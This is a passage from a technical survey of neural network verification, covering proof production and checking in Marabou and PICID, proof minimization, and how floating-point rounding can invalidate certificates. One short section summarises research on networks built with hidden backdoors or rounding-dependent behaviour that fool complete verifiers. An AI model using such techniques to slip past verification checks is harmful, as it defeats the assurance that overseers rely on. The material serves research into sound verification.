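A proof is a tree with the same shape as the verifier's search. Each fork splits on which branch one neuron takes, and each leaf is a case the verifier has ruled out. In the simplest format, a leaf is a system of linear constraints with no solution. The proof stores the multipliers that, by Farkas' lemma, combine these constraints into a contradiction such as −1.1 ≥ 0.

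For the running example at ε = 0.45, the whole proof has three parts.

| Part of the proof | Constraints and multipliers | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Lemma about the first neuron | 1 × (x₁ ≥ 0.55) and 1 × (x₂ ≥ 0.05) | z₁ ≥ 0.6, so h₁ = z₁ |
| Leaf with the second neuron active | 2 × (x₂ ≥ 0.05) | margin = 2x₂ ≥ 0.1 |
| Leaf with the second neuron inactive | 2 × (x₁ ≥ 0.55) and 1 × (x₂ − x₁ ≥ 0) | margin = x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.1 |

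On the inactive leaf, the earlier bound with β = 1 gives x₁ + x₂ = 2x₁ − (x₁ − x₂) ≥ 1.1. This contradicts the negated property, which requires a margin of zero or less. The checker only has to multiply and add, because the verifier has already found the multipliers.

The checker also confirms that the leaves cover both branches of every split neuron, so it rejects the tree if a bug makes the verifier skip even one subproblem. SoundnessBench detected this kind of bug only when the verifier skipped many subproblems.

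Small errors in the multipliers do little harm. If rounding had turned the 1 in the last row into 0.9, the checker could still derive a margin of at least 1.05. A verifier can therefore search in fast, inexact arithmetic and leave the exact calculation to the checker.

### Proofs from Marabou

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) added proofs to Marabou. During a search, Marabou tightens thousands of bounds, many of which never contribute to a contradiction. Storing a separate proof for each would take too much memory, so Marabou keeps two lists of multipliers per variable, one for its current lower bound and one for its current upper bound. It updates these lists so that they always refer back to the bounds set by the query, the splits and any recorded lemmas. Bounds that follow from the ReLU rather than from a linear equation enter the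 proof as lemmas, along with the name of the rule that justifies them.

The experiments used 180 collision-avoidance queries, of which 113 ended in "unsatisfiable". Producing proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking a proof usually took less time than finding it. However, Isac and colleagues had to switch off several of Marabou's bound-tightening steps because these could not yet produce proofs, so the full slowdown was probably greater.

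The proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves, and the checker rejected 77 of them. Those 77 affected 16 of the 113 queries, so the other 97 had fully checked proofs. Isac and colleagues passed each rejected leaf to cvc5, a general SMT solver, which proved every one in under 20 seconds. Marabou's answers were therefore right, although some of its multipliers were wrong, probably because of rounding. cvc5 can prove the few leaves where Marabou's arithmetic fails, but it could not have replaced Marabou, since in later experiments it solved no collision-avoidance query within two hours.

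Proofs can become very large. A counterexample is always short, but a format that gave every unsatisfiable query a short proof would imply NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. In Marabou, proof size depends heavily on the number of splits, and memory can run short even for small networks, as *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out.

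### Shrinking the proofs

In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) gave Marabou 16 gigabytes of memory for each of 180 collision-avoidance queries, and it ran out on 57 of them.

Their remedy works backwards from each leaf. It marks the lemmas used in the leaf's contradiction, then the lemmas used to derive those, and deletes the rest. A second step looks for lemmas that a proof uses but does not need. The inactive leaf above ends in −1.1 ≥ 0, but any negative number on the left would also give a contradiction. If a lemma had contributed 0.8 of that 1.1, the proof could use the older, looser bound instead and still end in −0.3 ≥ 0.

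The table gives averages before and after both steps. Proof size is the number of lists of multipliers.

| Queries | Proof size | Checking time (s) | Verification time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 302,021 → 53,145 | 66.4 → 8.2 | 266 → 288 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 163,592 → 51,493 | 13.8 → 2.8 | 87 → 105 |
| MNIST robustness | 49,202 → 11,550 | 1,633 → 365 | 1,278 → 1,406 |
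| Sentence classifiers | 55,067 → 10,063 | 5.9 → 1.0 | 14.7 → 15.9 |

On the MNIST queries, checking the original proofs took longer than finding them, so checking is not always the easy part.

Deleting unused lemmas accounts for most of the reduction. With that step alone, no collision-avoidance query ran out of memory, and the number of certificates rose from 82 to 107. The second step made the proofs smaller, but the number of certificates fell to 104 with one version and 96 with another. The extra analysis apparently used some of the time and memory it was supposed to save.

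### Storing only the tree

In *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, a proof lists only the branches that each leaf fixes, without the multipliers, and the checker uses Gurobi to confirm that each leaf has no solution. A verifier therefore only has to record its splits, however it computes its bounds. The team adapted both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to do this.

The checker does more work in exchange. A leaf may leave hundreds of neurons unstable, in which case Gurobi has to solve a mixed-integer problem and search again. In the extreme case, a proof could contain no splits, and Gurobi would repeat the whole verification. NeuralSAT's proofs averaged 95 leaves, with an average of 601 unstable neurons per leaf problem. α,β-CROWN's proofs averaged 230 leaves, with an average of 414 unstable neurons per leaf problem.

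The team used 400 robustness queries about 16 networks and allowed 1,000 seconds for verification, proof generation and checking together. NeuralSAT with the new checker completed 363 queries, and Marabou with its own checker completed 70. NeuralSAT is also the faster verifier, so these counts don't compare the checkers alone. The new checker confirmed between 93.7% and 99.4% of the proofs it received from NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN, each run in two settings. It failed to confirm the rest mainly because of complex mixed-integer problems at the leaves.

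A confirmed proof still depends on Gurobi, a large commercial program that uses floating-point arithmetic. Duong and colleagues suggest running several solvers to guard against errors in any one of them.

### Checking the checker

Marabou's original checker, which is written in C++ as part of Marabou, also computes in floating point, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025). If rounding makes a leaf's total slightly negative when it should be exactly zero, the checker could accept a contradiction that does not exist.

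*Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a replacement proof checker written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. The checker computes with exact numbers, and its developers have since formally proved its core correct. But it does not support basic optimisations that verifiers rely on, so it works only with small networks.

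*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) relies on a checker that has no correctness proof but is already widely used. PICID combines Marabou with a SAT solver and writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers. Carcara, an independent program, then checks them in exact arithmetic. When Marabou detects that its own multipliers do not work, PICID leaves a marked hole in the proof. The table covers the version that runs on 16 processor cores.

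| Networks | "Unsatisfiable" answers | Valid proof | Proof with a hole | Invalid proof | Checker ran out of time or memory | No proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 110 | 98 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Control systems | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 263 | 216 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 46 |
| MNIST | 215 | 207 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Isac and colleagues report that over 99% of the proofs were valid, but that percentage excludes the table's last two columns. Of all 598 answers, 527 (88%) have a fully checked proof. The 54 answers without a proof came from Marabou's preprocessing, which simplifies the query before proof production starts.

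PICID certified one control-system query for which Marabou found a counterexample. The holes in PICID's proof marked the cases it might have settled wrongly, so a developer would know where to look for the error.

Producing checkable proofs slows verification. On the collision-avoidance queries that every tool solved, NeuralSAT took 49 seconds on average to reach "unsatisfiable" and PICID took 128. NeuralSAT also reached that answer more often, 135 times compared with PICID's 110, but only 58 of its answers had a checked proof, compared with 98 of PICID's.

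A verifier whose code has been proved correct would not need a separate proof for each query. Aleksandrov, Jackisch and Völlinger presented such a verifier in 2026, the Rocq-NN-Roll Prover, which is written and proved correct in the proof assistant Rocq. So far it handles networks with only a few neurons, according to Isac and colleagues.

None of the proofs from Marabou or PICID covers preprocessing, and none can reveal an exporter's sign error like the one described earlier.

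### The same network in 32-bit arithmetic

Even with the right weights and signs, these proofs concern a network that computes with real numbers. Most networks run in floating-point arithmetic, often in the 32-bit format, which keeps 24 significant binary digits. From 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 up to twice that number, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 therefore changes nothing, just as adding 1 to 256 did in BF16. In 32-bit arithmetic,

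(16777216 + 1) − 16777216 = 0.

Suppose a network's first neuron computes h = ReLU(x + 16777216), its second computes g = ReLU(h − 16777216), and the margin is g − 0.5. For x between 0.9 and 1, the exact margin is x − 0.5, which is at least 0.4, so a proof of robustness exists and an exact checker will accept it. The 32-bit program computes g = 0 for all of these inputs, so its margin is −0.5 and it returns the other class.

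In networks with more ordinary numbers, rounding matters mainly when the scores are nearly tied. For the two-neuron network at ε = 0.45, each addition is off by at most about 10⁻⁷, and the smallest margin is 0.1, so the certificate also holds for the 32-bit program. At ε = 0.49999999 the exact network is still robust, but at the input (1, 0.00000002) the program rounds both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ to 1, so the scores tie.

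Rounding can also break a property that holds in exact arithmetic. The activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x grows, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that its 32-bit version can. It returns 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.93749994 at x ≈ 15.0000029. For the second input, adding 1 gives a denominator just above 16, where 32-bit floating-point numbers are twice as far apart as they are just below 16. The computer rounds this denominator up by enough to lower the quotient.

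### Rounding as an attack

In 2021, two teams exploited rounding errors. Jia and Rinard, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for inputs at which a trained network violated a robustness property that a complete verifier had certified. Zombori and colleagues, in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built networks with a hidden backdoor that a complete verifier missed. Such an attack could use a calculation like the one above, whose exact value differs greatly from its floating-point result.

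*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) extends the attack to the computer that runs the network. It describes networks whose output depends on the order and precision of the additions, so they behave well in one environment and badly in another. All the verifiers tested were vulnerable. Because an adversary designs these networks, they can't be used to estimate how often rounding invalidates a certificate by accident. They matter most to someone verifying a network from an unknown source.

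### Counterexamples that depend on the computer

The same problem arose without any adversary in the 2025 competition, where some counterexamples worked on only one computer. When the organisers allowed an error of 0.000001, the number of wrong answers rose from 2 to 20 for CORA and from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT. These increases of 18 and 12 equal the numbers of SoundnessBench proofs that the two tools lost under the looser check, so the whole change comes from a single benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The figures are therefore weak evidence about ordinary queries.

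A tolerance can also make a robust network appear to have a counterexample. At ε = 0.4999999, the smallest margin of the two-neuron network is 0.0000002, so the network is robust, but with a tolerance of 0.000001 the input (1, 0.0000001) would count as a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues give this as the reason for the stricter 2026 rule on counterexamples.

The fixed software environment introduced that year makes the verdict reproducible. But the run that decides the verdict is also subject to rounding, so a borderline counterexample may be valid in that environment but not in others. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that no choice of reference software can settle such cases for every implementation.

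### Rounding outwards

One remedy is to round every interval outwards, the lower end down and the upper end up. In 32-bit arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 then becomes the interval from 16,777,216 to 16,777,218. Subtracting 16,777,216 leaves the interval from 0 to 2, which contains both the exact result, 1, and the computed one, 0. For the network above, the interval for the margin would run from −0.5 to 1.5, so the verifier would return "unknown" instead of a false certificate.

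The calculation is fast. *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks* (Szász and Bánhelyi, 2024) compares several methods that account for their own rounding errors. The table gives the average width of the output range when each input can vary over an interval of width 0.02.

| Network | Plain intervals | Symbolic propagation | Zonotopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers of 100 | 9.62 | 0.56 | 1.06 |
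| 4 layers of 1,024 | 1,088.51 | 1.20 | 9.35 |
| 6 layers of 500 | 35.15 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

Each calculation took less than 0.1 seconds on a CPU and less than 0.005 seconds on a GPU. A verifier can also control rounding error and remain competitive. In the report by Kaulen and colleagues, PyRAT's team describes it as sound for floating-point arithmetic, and it came third in both 2025 and 2026.

However, a verifier can account for all the rounding in its own arithmetic and still miss the rounding in the network's. Suppose a network computes (y + x) − y, where the input y is close to 16,777,216. Symbolic propagation cancels y and leaves x, which is right for real numbers, but the program may return 0. This cancellation makes symbolic bounds tight, but it also removes the step in which the program rounds. To account for the program's rounding, the verifier would have to add an error term for each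 of the network's operations.

The order of the additions matters too, as it did for the BF16 model in the worked case. If the verifier adds 1 + 1 before adding 16,777,216, every step is exact and outward rounding does not widen the interval. A program that starts with 16,777,216 and adds the 1s one at a time gets a result outside that interval. Software libraries often rearrange sums for speed, so the order the program will use may be unknown during verification.

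A standard error bound holds for any order of summation. When a 32-bit program adds up n products, its error is at most about n × 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the sum of their absolute values. If the certified margin exceeds the total allowance for rounding error across all layers, the certificate also holds for the program. For the two-neuron network at ε = 0.45, the allowance is tiny compared with the margin of 0.1. For the network that adds 16,777,216, it is larger than the margin of 0.4, so the verifier would correctly withhold the certificate. In deep, wide networks, the allowance can be far larger than the actual error, because it is calculated as if every rounding error were as harmful as possible, and later layers can amplify it.

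### Exact fractions

Somani's verifier and Carcara avoid rounding by computing with fractions, which grow with depth. The product of two 32-bit weights can need 48 significant binary digits, and multiplying by a weight from another layer can add 24 more. Somani's folding stayed fast because the circuit is short and required no search. Checking a long search exactly takes much longer. Without parallel processing, PICID took 631 seconds on average to certify a collision-avoidance query, and Carcara took 503 seconds to check the proof.

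Fractions work for piecewise-linear networks, but the exponentials in softmax and the square root in layer normalisation generally produce numbers that no fraction can represent exactly. Exact arithmetic also removes only the verifier's rounding errors and leaves those of the program that runs the network. Somani's comparison with PyTorch found only tiny differences, but it tested particular runs and does not bound the error under perturbation.

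### Verifying the program itself

A software verifier analyses the code that the computer will run, including its number formats and the order of its operations. Manino and colleagues tested eight such tools on 912 C programs, ranging from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The correct answers were known in advance, some from the way the programs were built and others from exhaustive testing, which is possible for a function of one 32-bit number because it has only about 4.3 billion possible inputs.

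On average, the tools gave correct answers for 11% of the programs, wrong answers for 3%, and no answer for the other 86%, so about one in five of their answers was wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Many also lacked full support for standard mathematical functions such as tanh, but supplying explicit code for them made no visible difference.

The tests used the settings from the 2024 software verification competition, so the results may understate what current versions of the tools can do. Most of the tools improved greatly between 2023 and 2024, after Manino and colleagues released an earlier set of programs. The new set became part of the competition in 2026, but the tools have improved less since it was released.

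A proof at this level would also depend on how the mathematical functions are implemented, since standard C libraries round differently. CORE-MATH, a library of correctly rounded functions with formally verified algorithms, removes that ambiguity for the functions it covers, but some of them use 128-bit arithmetic, which most software verifiers do not support. The competition supplies its networks in the ONNX format, which does not record enough of these details, so anyone who wants a proof about the executed code has to choose the number format, the order of operations and the mathematical library before verification begins.
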